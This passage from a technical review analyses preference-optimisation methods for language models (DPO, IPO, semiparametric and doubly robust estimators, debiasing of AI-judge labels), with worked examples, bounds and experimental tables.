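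Excess loss is hard to interpret, so Wills and colleagues relate it to *contextual preference accuracy*. This is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. An unchanged ratio counts as half. Because labellers disagree, even a perfect predictor scores below 100%, with an accuracy equal to the average share of labellers in the majority.

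They show that the shortfall from that maximum is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$. This is a standard result for the logistic loss, and the bound is loose. To guarantee accuracy within one percentage point of the maximum, the excess loss must be below 0.00005. For the two-group pool, the curl bound allows a shortfall of 7.5 points, although the fitted scores order every pair correctly, so the real shortfall is zero. In the cycle, the maximum over pairs of different responses is 66.7%. DPO's equal scores achieve 50%, while any strict ranking would achieve 55.6%, so the scores with the lowest loss are not the most accurate scores.

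High accuracy does not guarantee better responses. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and training changes them to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The ratio of the first probability to the second has doubled, so a comparison that the first response won counts as a success. But both responses have lost most of their probability to the third, which may be terrible. The measure also does not reflect the size of each change, and it averages over the pairs in the data, which may be unlike the responses the trained policy produces. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish an improvement in generated text.

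### What pooling does to average satisfaction

When labellers have different scores, there is no single true reward to recover, and a developer has to choose a target. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the average of the labellers' scores. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. They assume that each labeller follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with scores between 0 and some maximum $B$, and that the number of labels is unlimited.

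Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 10% of labellers score response A at 5 and everything else at 0, while the other 90% score A at 0 and everything else at 0.22. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so A wins half of its comparisons with every other response. A's average score is 0.50 and the others' is 0.20, but if each labeller judges only one pair, no method can distinguish A from the others. Equal scores for all responses fit the pooled data exactly, so the triangle condition holds. A triangle-curl of zero therefore shows that some score fits the choices, but that score may differ from the labellers' average.

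The reason is that the logistic function flattens out. A labeller with a score difference of 5 chooses the favourite 99% of the time, which is less than twice as often as a coin would, so intense preferences count for too little. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per labeller, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{B}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-B}}{1-e^{-B}}$$

when there are many responses. At $B = 5$ this is 2.5. Without a limit on KL divergence, Bradley-Terry fitting has a distortion of at most the square of that expression, or 6.4.

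With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially in $B$. A small version of their construction has three responses, A, B and C. Their scores are 1, 0 and 5 for 96% of labellers, and 0, 5 and 0 for the other 4%. The averages are 0.96, 0.20 and 4.80. Labellers prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons. Against C, however, B wins 4.6% of the time and A wins 3.7%, because the minority's strong preference for B outweighs the majority's mild preference for A. If the data contain 150 comparisons of A with C and 150 of B with C for every comparison of A with B, the fit gives B a reward 0.14 higher than A's.

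This would be harmless if the policy could choose C. But suppose the reference policy divides its probability between A and B and almost never produces C. A policy that must stay within a KL divergence of $\log 2$ from the reference can put little probability on C, but it can move nearly all its probability to B. Its average score is then about 0.20, when 0.96 was available.

The construction needs comparison data that look very different from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential growth persists under the sampling that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, where both responses come from that policy. If pairs are sampled in a correlated way instead of independently, Bradley-Terry fitting can have unbounded distortion at a fixed $B$. Optimising win rate avoids the exponential growth and attains the minimum above.

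### Finer distinctions between responses

Whether a model encounters a cycle depends on which responses it can tell apart. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study a reward model that turns a response into a list of features and computes a score from them. They divide its excess loss into *embedding loss*, which arises when the features merge responses that labellers treat differently, and *agreement cost*, which arises when no score fits the preferences that the features preserve.

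They illustrate this with the same two-thirds cycle, where the three responses have the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish response 1 from response 3. Response 2 loses to one of them as often as it beats the other, so the merged data show no preference, equal scores fit them perfectly, and all of the loss is embedding loss. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, so the whole cycle remains in the data and all of the loss is agreement cost.

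In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, adding features lowered embedding loss and raised agreement cost for both reward models and DPO. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which Dong and colleagues read as evidence that richer representations can perform worse.

That reading goes further than the decomposition supports. In the cycle, the total excess loss is 0.0378 with either one feature or two. More generally, adding a feature cannot raise a model's lowest achievable loss, because the model can still produce every score it could before. In the synthetic experiments, each larger set of features contains the smaller one and every distinguishable group of responses has its own free score, so any increase in the total there must come from imperfect fitting or estimation. Richer features change the kind of error and may worsen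 overfitting, but they do not create an error that a coarser model would have avoided.

### Data that fit by construction

A developer can also make the triangle condition hold by the way the pairs are assembled. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. The score is then

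$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

A common shortcut is to have a strong model write all the preferred responses and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The resulting preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model if each response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one, because the log-odds of any pair are the difference between the two scores. Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that any preferences that fit a Bradley-Terry model could have come from some pair of distributions like these.

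The resulting score measures how characteristic a response is of the strong model, regardless of its quality. If the weak model is also the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the closed-form solution multiplies $p_-$ by $p_+/p_-$, so tabular DPO reproduces the strong model. This may be useful, but training directly on the strong model's responses has the same target.

### Guarantees about ranking

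Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for certain model classes, a low DPO loss gives no guarantee that the model ranks pairs correctly. In these classes, every model gives almost equal scores to the two responses in some pairs, such as near-synonyms. Suppose labellers always prefer one response in such a pair, and no model can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. The best model ranks the pair correctly and has a loss of 0.688. A model that gives every response the same score has a nearly equal loss of 0.693, but counts as ranking the pair wrongly.

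This does not contradict the accuracy inequality of Wills and colleagues, because they measure excess loss relative to the best predictor of any kind, which would have zero loss here. Mohri and Zhong measure it relative to the best model in the class. The failure arises because the model class is limited, and it can occur even when the labellers are perfectly consistent.

There is only a weak case for Mohri and Zhong's view that their condition on the class is natural for neural networks. They also assume that some model in the class ranks any given pair correctly. If a developer can multiply that model's scores by any factor, the difference between the pair's scores can become as large as desired, and the condition fails. Elsewhere in the paper, they rely on this freedom to scale scores to explain why margins work well for language models. The negative result is more plausible for short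 fine-tuning runs, which keep the scores within bounds.

Their remedy, SA-DPO, subtracts a margin from the reward difference inside the loss, so the preferred response's reward has to exceed the other's by that margin. The margin grows with the distance in meaning between the two responses. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, SA-DPO raised ranking accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0% on pairs with distinct meanings, and from 59.0% to 70.0% on the most similar fifth of pairs. With Qwen2.5 7B, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons.

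The explanation for these gains is less well supported. Mohri and Zhong argue that SA-DPO relaxes the demand on near-synonyms, but DPO has no margin to relax, and the two losses are equal when the responses are identical. In a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, SA-DPO reached an implicit margin of about 6.32 and DPO reached 1.70. SA-DPO apparently pushed near-synonyms further apart, the opposite of its stated purpose.

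A margin also distorts reward estimates. If labellers prefer one response 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry difference is 1, but a margin of 1 moves the minimum of the loss to 1.65. For a true difference of 2, the minimum is at 2.88. If labellers' preferences among three responses give true differences of 1, 1 and 2, they satisfy the triangle condition, but the margin changes the targets to 1.65, 1.65 and 2.88, which violate it by 0.42.

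Mohri and Zhong's bounds remain valid when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but they include extra terms for the gap between the best model in the class and the best separate prediction for each pair. The bounds still assume a single score for each response. When preferences form a cycle, no such scores fit, and the extra terms reflect this without reducing the error.

### When only the curve is wrong

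Some preferences violate the triangle condition even though a score exists. Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and labellers follow Bradley-Terry except that they answer at random in a fifth of comparisons. They then choose the higher-reward response 68% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 80% when they differ by 2, so the curl is 0.14. The probability of a choice still depends only on the reward difference, but through the curve $0.1 + 0.8\,\sigma(t)$ instead of $\sigma(t)$.

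The two-group pool is also of this kind. Both groups' scores are multiples of (2, 1, 0), so the pooled probability is always the average of $\sigma(2t)$ and one half, where $t$ is the difference between these scores. With equal counts, DPO recovers evenly spaced scores with steps of 0.63, whereas the average scores have steps of 1. It therefore returns the right family of policies, and lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.63 would correct the result. Uneven counts can also distort the spacing. If comparisons of responses 2 and 3 are very rare, the steps approach 0.80 and 0.25, and no choice of $\beta$ makes them equal. No increasing curve can describe the cycle, because it would need three positive score differences that sum to zero.

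*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* offers a way to learn the policy without knowing the curve. It assumes that

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Psi\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

for some unknown non-decreasing $\Psi$. The derivation of DPO carries over, except that the unknown curve absorbs the scale of the reward. Every candidate policy therefore reduces a comparison to a single number, the difference between its two log-ratios. Econometricians call this a *single-index model*.

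For each candidate policy, PSPO, the simplest version of the method, computes this number for every comparison in the data and finds the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the labels from those numbers. It then selects the policy whose curve predicts the labels best. DPO performs the same search with the curve fixed as logistic.

Refitting a curve for each policy makes the loss rough and hard to optimise. A second version, OSPO, estimates the curve by a smooth regression of the labels on the current policy's numbers, inserts the estimate into the likelihood and then improves the policy. OSPO is constructed so that a small error of size $\epsilon$ in the curve affects the policy only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$.

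Even when the curve is free to take any shape, the triangle condition rules out some sets of scores that are in the right order. Under the true curve, the reward differences for 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 must add up to the difference for 1 over 3. If the data contain enough triples with differences of many sizes, only multiplication by a constant preserves all these sums, so the spacing of the rewards is determined up to an overall scale.

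For a given $\beta$, the optimal policy depends on the scale of the reward. The semiparametric method fixes the average divergence from the reference policy instead of $\beta$, and rescales the learned log-ratios until the divergence reaches the chosen value. A developer can therefore decide how far the policy may move without knowing how strongly labellers feel.

The guarantees require, above all, that the policy class contain the optimal policy, which is the assumption that Gopalan and colleagues dispute. If it does not, the single number computed from each comparison may be wrong for every available policy, and a flexible curve may hide the error instead of correcting it. The pairs must also cover the reference policy's responses, and the same curve must apply to all comparisons. This last condition fails if labellers guess more often on difficult prompts or if different groups rank the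 responses differently. The paper presents its experiments, on synthetic data and on Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback, as a proof of concept.

### The same fault in two-stage RLHF

None of these failures is specific to DPO. A Bradley-Terry reward model is subject to the same triangle condition. If the reward model has unlimited capacity and the policy is tabular, RLHF returns the same policy as DPO, by the earlier argument for matching classes, which does not depend on how labellers choose. On the cycle with counts of 10, 10 and 1, both methods give response 1 a probability of 51%. Gölz and colleagues conclude from this equivalence that DPO and RLHF have the same distortion.

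Optimising the policy more thoroughly does not help, because reinforcement learning maximises whatever scores the first stage produces. Collecting new comparisons does not remove the curl either, because this changes the weight on each pair but leaves the labellers' log-odds inconsistent.

Because RLHF trains a separate reward model, a developer can replace the logistic curve in the first stage without changing the second. The semiparametric method makes the same correction inside a DPO-style loss, so a wrong preference model alone is no reason to prefer RLHF to DPO. Any advantage of RLHF must come from one of the other failures, such as a policy class that is too small for a reward that does exist.

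## Optimising win rate instead of a score

When no score explains labellers' choices, a developer can stop looking for one and train the policy to win comparisons. The quantity to maximise is then the policy's *total preference*, the probability that labellers prefer one of its responses to one from the reference policy:

$$P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

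This probability is defined even when preferences run in a cycle, and for the reference policy itself it is 0.5. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) derived identity preference optimisation (IPO) from this objective, with the usual KL penalty added. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the objective and looked for a more reliable way to estimate it from data.

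### A target without rewards

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that a single response $y$ beats a response from the reference policy. The closed-form solution behind DPO still applies, with $P(y)$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y)/\beta}.$$

For the three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy, the win rates $P(y)$ are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.30. These are much closer together than the rewards, so the same $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the best response gets a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.67 when the objective uses the rewards. Comparing the two kinds of method at equal $\beta$ is therefore misleading.

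*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues for win rate on principle. It proves that only a form of win rate against a fixed opponent respects both the labellers' preferences and how often the model gives each response. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails this test because it may count pairs the model would almost never produce. Gölz and colleagues' result on distortion also favours win rate.

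If true rewards do exist, though, win rate can favour a different policy than average reward does, because a win by a wide margin counts for little more than an ordinary win. Suppose the reference policy always earns a reward of 0. One new policy always earns 1, and another earns 5 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 2 compared with 1, but the lower total preference, 0.63 compared with 0.73.

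Total preference also depends on the opponent, and one way around this is to let the policy play against itself. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), Calandriello and colleagues showed that minimising the IPO loss on fresh pairs from the current policy amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

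### Certain preferences and the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place RLHF, DPO and IPO in one family of methods that maximise the average of some increasing function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the identity, $\Psi(p) = p$.

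Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to them, and so does raising it from 98.2% to 99.3%. If labellers always prefer one response, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal policy gives the other response a probability of zero. The KL penalty can't prevent this at any finite $\beta$, because infinity divided by $\beta$ is still infinity.

Labellers are seldom unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of labellers prefer A to B, three randomly chosen labellers will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Hu and colleagues noted that this is why a flexible model's DPO loss has no minimum on such data.

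Two-stage RLHF trains on the same labels, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that its reward model protects it. Developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and gives finite scores, which allow the KL penalty to keep constraining the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation.

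### A finite target for each pair

With $\Psi(p) = p$ the quantity in the exponent lies between 0 and 1, so training can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Taking the ratio of the closed-form solution for two responses gives the condition that the optimal policy must meet:

$$\log \rho_\pi(y) - \log \rho_\pi(y') = \frac{P(y) - P(y')}{\beta}.$$

The left-hand side is the change in the pair log-ratio from its reference value. IPO fits this condition by least squares. The win probabilities on the right are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the label of a single comparison can replace their difference. For any particular pair, the label is a biased estimate of that difference, since its mean is $p^*(y \succ y')$. The errors cancel over all pairs because the left-hand side is a function of $y$ minus the same function of $y'$.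 This requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same policy.

Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first the target is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. Combining the two gives the IPO loss, up to a constant factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log \rho_\pi(y_w) - \log \rho_\pi(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

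DPO's loss keeps falling as the pair log-ratio increases, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at an increase of exactly $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. When labellers disagree, opposite labels give targets of opposite sign, so a response that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another has an average target of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$.

Suppose A always beats B and the reference policy is uniform. IPO gives A a probability of 0.51 at $\beta = 10$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO gives it a probability of 1 at every $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran no tests on language models, but they confirmed this behaviour by gradient descent on three responses, where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c once each. DPO drove the probability of a to 1 at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They also report that DPO drives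 the probability of a response that never wins to 0. This failure should be more common than the first, since a small dataset leaves many responses without a single win.

### The ranking that IPO and DPO share

In one example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, IPO seems to choose a better response than DPO. The first three of four responses form a cycle in which the first beats the second 99% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first. They attribute this to the lopsided 99% win rate.

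The DPO objective cannot be the cause if all the pairs are equally frequent. When both responses come from the reference policy and the policy class is tabular, setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero gives, for every response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big)\big] = P(y).$$

The left-hand side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so DPO's implicit rewards rank the responses by $P(y)$, as IPO does. The fourth response has the highest $P(y)$, at 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the first. A fully trained DPO policy would therefore favour the fourth too, so the reported difference must come from the sampling of preferences or from the training. Under this sampling scheme, dropping the Bradley-Terry model changes how far the policy moves towards each response but not the order in which it favours them, even when preferences are cyclic.

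On a reused dataset, minimising the IPO loss is no longer equivalent to optimising total preference. In the two-thirds cycle with counts of 10, 10 and 1, each response has a total preference of 0.5 against a uniform reference policy, so the policy should stay uniform. At $\beta = 1$, IPO gives response 1 a probability of 38%, which is closer to a third than DPO's 51% but still depends on the pair counts.

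A limited policy class causes the same problem for IPO. Minimising the IPO loss is a weighted least-squares projection onto the pair log-ratios the class can express. In the one-parameter example, IPO moves $\theta$ the wrong way on the skewed counts and only to −0.10 on the balanced ones. IPO corrects overfitting to near-certain labels and does not need the Bradley-Terry model, but it does not resolve Gopalan and colleagues' objection.

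*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the squared loss controls the ratio between two responses, not the distance of either from the reference policy. The loss therefore does not rule out likelihood displacement. Because the target is a fixed shift from the reference value, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that a small shift may leave the preferred response less likely than the other.

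### Three estimates of one win rate

Xu and colleagues ask how to use labelled pairs sampled from the reference policy to estimate $P(\pi)$ for a given policy $\pi$. Their method, doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), combines two standard estimates.

The *direct estimate* uses a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$ that predicts the probability that $y$ beats $y'$. The developer samples responses from $\pi$ and averages the predicted probability that they beat the responses in the dataset. Any systematic error in $\hat g$ directly biases the estimate.

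*Importance sampling* uses only the recorded labels. It weights each response in the data by the importance ratio $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that responses $\pi$ would give more often count for more. With $Z = 1$ if the first response won and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{IS}} = \tfrac12\, \text{mean}\big[w(y_1)\,Z + w(y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

The method needs no preference model, but it needs the probability with which each response entered the data. If other models wrote the responses, the developer has to estimate these probabilities.

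The doubly robust estimate begins with the direct one and adds a correction:

$$\hat P_{\text{DR}} = \hat P_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac12\, \text{mean}\big[\big(w(y_1) - w(y_2)\big)\big(Z - \hat g(y_1,y_2)\big)\big].$$

The last bracket is the preference model's error on a labelled pair. These errors average to zero if the model is right, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, their weighted average equals the direct estimate's error and cancels it.

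Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly between two responses, A and B, and labellers prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons. The policy being evaluated always answers A. Its opponent also answers A half the time, which counts as 0.5, so the true total preference is $\frac12(0.5) + \frac12(0.8) = 0.65$. A preference model that always predicts 0.5 gives a direct estimate of 0.50. The importance ratios are 2 for A and 0 for B. A mixed pair contributes 0.3 to the correction on average, and a pair of identical responses contributes nothing. Half of the pairs are mixed, so the correction is 0.15 and the combined estimate is 0.65.

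The next table adds a developer who wrongly believes that the reference policy answers A 80% of the time, which lowers the ratio for A from 2 to 1.25.

| Preference model | Assumed reference probability of A | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

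In the last row, the ratio for A is 37.5% too small, so the correction is also 37.5% smaller than the 0.15 needed. This leaves an error of 0.375 × 0.15, or about 0.056. That is smaller than the error of either simple estimate, but combining two wrong models does not always reduce the error. If the developer believed that the reference policy answers A only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 10, the correction 0.75 and the estimate 1.25, which is impossible for a probability.

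Statisticians developed this kind of estimator for missing data and treatment effects. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) had already used one to train language models on texts with numerical ratings. In that setting, an experimenter assigns texts to readers at random, so the sampling probabilities are known and the correction removes bias even if the outcome model is poor. That guarantee does not hold for preference datasets collected from several language models.

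### Bounds with a product of errors

DRPO searches the policy class for the policy with the highest $\hat P_{\text{DR}}$ minus the KL penalty. Xu and colleagues bound how far its total preference falls short of the best in the class. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bound is

$$\beta + \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right\| \cdot \big\|\hat g - g^*\big\|,$$

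where $v$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $g^*$ is the true preference probability, and the norms are root-mean-square errors. If each of the two models is off by 0.1, the product is 0.01. If either is exact, the product vanishes, which is the sense in which the method is doubly robust.

The bound does not require the policy class to contain the optimal policy. This differs from DPO and IPO, which project onto the class instead of searching it for the highest objective. In the one-parameter example with skewed counts, DRPO moves towards the best response if its preference model is accurate, but away from it if the model always predicts 0.5. In the second case, the correction has the same imbalance as the skewed pairs because they are not a sample from the uniform reference policy.

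When the Bradley-Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues also bound each method's shortfall in expected reward. With plenty of data and a well-chosen $\beta$, the remaining term in the bound is the reward model's error for PPO, the error in the assumed reference policy for DPO, and the product of the two errors for DRPO. They conclude that DRPO is generally more robust.

These are upper bounds, so a method with a larger bound may still do better. The omitted constants also matter. If importance ratios can be as large as $1/\epsilon$, the PPO term has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and the DRPO term has an extra factor of $1/\epsilon$. With ratios of up to 10,000, DRPO's term is smaller only if the reference policy's error is below about 1%, assuming the other constants are equal.

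The DPO bound is loose in at least one important case. With a tabular policy class, the derivation of DPO holds for any fixed reference policy that gives every response a positive probability, whether or not that policy produced the data. In the example with A and B at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of A by $4^{10}$, about a million. It chooses A almost every time whether the assumed reference policy gives A a probability of 20% or 80%, so the error in the reference policy makes almost no difference.

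Xu and colleagues argue that their bounds are tight. They identify settings where PPO's loss grows in proportion to the reward error, and others where a wrong reference policy leaves DPO with a loss that more data cannot remove. These cases show that no one can improve the bounds in general, but not which method performs better on a given dataset.

### DRPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue

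Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator alone, on film reviews from the IMDb dataset. They fine-tuned a model to write reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and trained a second policy with DPO. In the version with a 125-million-parameter model, the DPO policy's true total preference was 0.681. They estimated total preference from samples of different sizes. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as a wrong preference model, and the model from before fine-tuning as a wrong reference policy.

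With the small model, the error was large only when both parts were wrong. They repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter model and obtained these mean squared errors:

| Parts that are wrong | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
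| Both | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

Getting either the preference model or the reference policy right helps considerably, as the theory predicts. But when only the reference policy is correct, the error almost stops falling after 2,000 comparisons, at a typical size of 0.13, when in theory it should fall to zero. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the importance ratios at 100 in this condition, which introduces a bias that more data does not remove.

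At each policy update, DRPO samples two or three new responses per prompt, uses the preference model to compare them with the dataset's responses, and adds the correction from the labelled pairs. A developer therefore has to train a second model and generate text throughout training, neither of which DPO requires.

The first training task was TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, with a model of 1 billion parameters. DRPO used the same Bradley-Terry reward model as PPO, and GPT-4o mini judged the summaries. DRPO did substantially better than PPO and DPO, and beat seven variants of DPO:

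| Opponent on TL;DR | DRPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | 98.5% |
| CPO | 90.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% |
| RSO | 69.5% |
| rDPO | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% |
| ORPO | 57.5% |

The result against IPO is too good to be informative. Xu and colleagues observe that IPO and DRPO maximise the same objective when data are unlimited, so IPO's near-total defeat suggests that the IPO run went wrong. They left the DPO variants at default settings but tried three values of $\beta$ for PPO. The narrowest win, 57.5% over ORPO, may be due to chance. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which would fit 200 comparisons per opponent, and the 95% interval would then run from about 51% to 64%.

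On HH, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the results were closer. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly tied with DPO. With a more general preference model that allows cyclic preferences, DRPO did best on held-out prompts from HH, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, it only matched cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, three DPO variants designed for mislabelled pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that HH contains many such pairs and that DRPO would improve with a preference model that accounted for them.

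The comparisons with DPO and its variants don't isolate the effect of a single difference, because DRPO also trains on fresh samples and uses a preference model. PPO is the fairer baseline because it does both. The nine baselines don't include a version of DRPO without its correction term, which would show whether double robustness accounts for the gains.

### Importance ratios of whole responses

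The importance ratio of a response is the product of its per-token ratios, so it varies enormously between responses. Suppose at every step the trained policy makes half of the reference policy's likely tokens 20% more probable and the other half 20% less. The squared ratio then averages 1.04 per token and about 50 for a 100-token response. A few responses carry most of the weight, so 50,000 comparisons give roughly as much information about the policy as 1,000 drawn from the policy itself.

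Xu and colleagues name this variance as a limitation and clip the ratios to between 0.04 and 2.5 during training. Over 100 tokens, an average rise of 1% in each token's probability is enough to reach the upper limit. Clipping keeps training stable and prevents absurd estimates such as the 1.25 above, but it weakens the guarantee where the policy has changed most. If a policy learned always to give a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the correct ratio would be 100, and a cap of 2.5 would supply about a fortieth of the correction. DRPO would then optimise little more than the preference model's predictions, and an error in that model would do about as much damage as a wrong reward model does in PPO.

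The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the ratios are bounded above, and it proves nothing about responses that the reference policy never gives. IPO's proof needs a similar assumption. If the data never include some response, many different policies minimise the IPO loss equally well.

### Correcting the labels of AI judges

The same kind of correction can also address bias in the preference labels. Developers increasingly use language models to choose between responses because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. These models tend to favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers like their own. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI labels with a smaller set of human labels and offers debiased versions of DPO and IPO.

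Debiased DPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs and corrects it using pairs that humans have labelled. The AI judge labels those pairs too, and the method subtracts the average difference between the loss with the judge's labels and the loss with the human labels. Suppose humans prefer A to B 60% of the time and the judge does so 80% of the time. DPO on the judge's labels learns a reward difference of 1.39 instead of 0.41. The same 20-point gap appears in the human-labelled pairs, so the correction removes it and restores the difference of 0.41. If different models wrote the two sets of responses, the method uses an estimated density ratio to reweight the human-labelled pairs to match the AI-labelled ones.

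The correction brings back the problem that IPO was designed to solve. On a pair where human and judge agree, the correction is zero. Where they disagree, the difference between the two DPO losses is linear in the implicit reward difference, so raising the implicit reward of the human's choice relative to the other response lowers the total loss at a constant rate. A flexible enough policy could increase this difference without limit on the few human-labelled pairs. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theorem by assuming bounded rewards. They also assume the Bradley-Terry model and a policy class that can express the true reward.

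DIPO, the debiased version of IPO, resembles DRPO with the AI judge as the preference model. The judge compares new responses from the policy with new responses from the reference policy, and DIPO subtracts the judge's weighted error on the human-labelled pairs. Xia and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate is as precise as possible when the policy is fixed, but they state that the result does not extend to learning a policy.

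In the experiments, the judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. A fifth of the training pairs had target labels, and the rest had the judge's labels. For summaries and dialogue, the "human" labels came from another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also evaluated the results, as did GPT-6 Luna. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference summaries or the dataset's preferred replies.

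| Task and judge | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all clean | IPO, mixed labels | DIPO | IPO, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |

Debiased DPO improved on ordinary DPO in every row, and under the Haiku judge it closed about a third of the gap to training on clean labels. The margins of error are about 1.2 points for summaries and 1.9 for dialogue, excluding variation between training runs. DIPO did slightly worse than IPO on summaries under the GPT judge. The main comparisons do not include a policy trained on the clean fifth alone, so they do not establish how much the AI labels contributed. IPO's respectable results on the same summarisation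 task are further evidence that its 98.5% loss rate against DRPO was due more to the training run than to the objective.

The DIPO+ variant adds a second term that uses only the human labels. It reached 75.8% on summaries with Haiku as the judge, six points above DIPO. Xia and colleagues point out that the extra term also halves the effective $\beta$, so a weaker KL penalty may account for some of the gain. Running DIPO at half its $\beta$ would separate the two effects.

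The importance weights contributed little. Setting the density ratio to 1 lowered debiased DPO's win rate on summaries by only 0.6 points under the Haiku judge. For DIPO, Xia and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, far more tightly than DRPO does, and a wider range of 0.7 to 1.43 made the results worse under both judges. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing human and AI labels on the same pairs. The clipping also keeps the weights so close to 1 that the theorems, which assume no clipping, barely apply.

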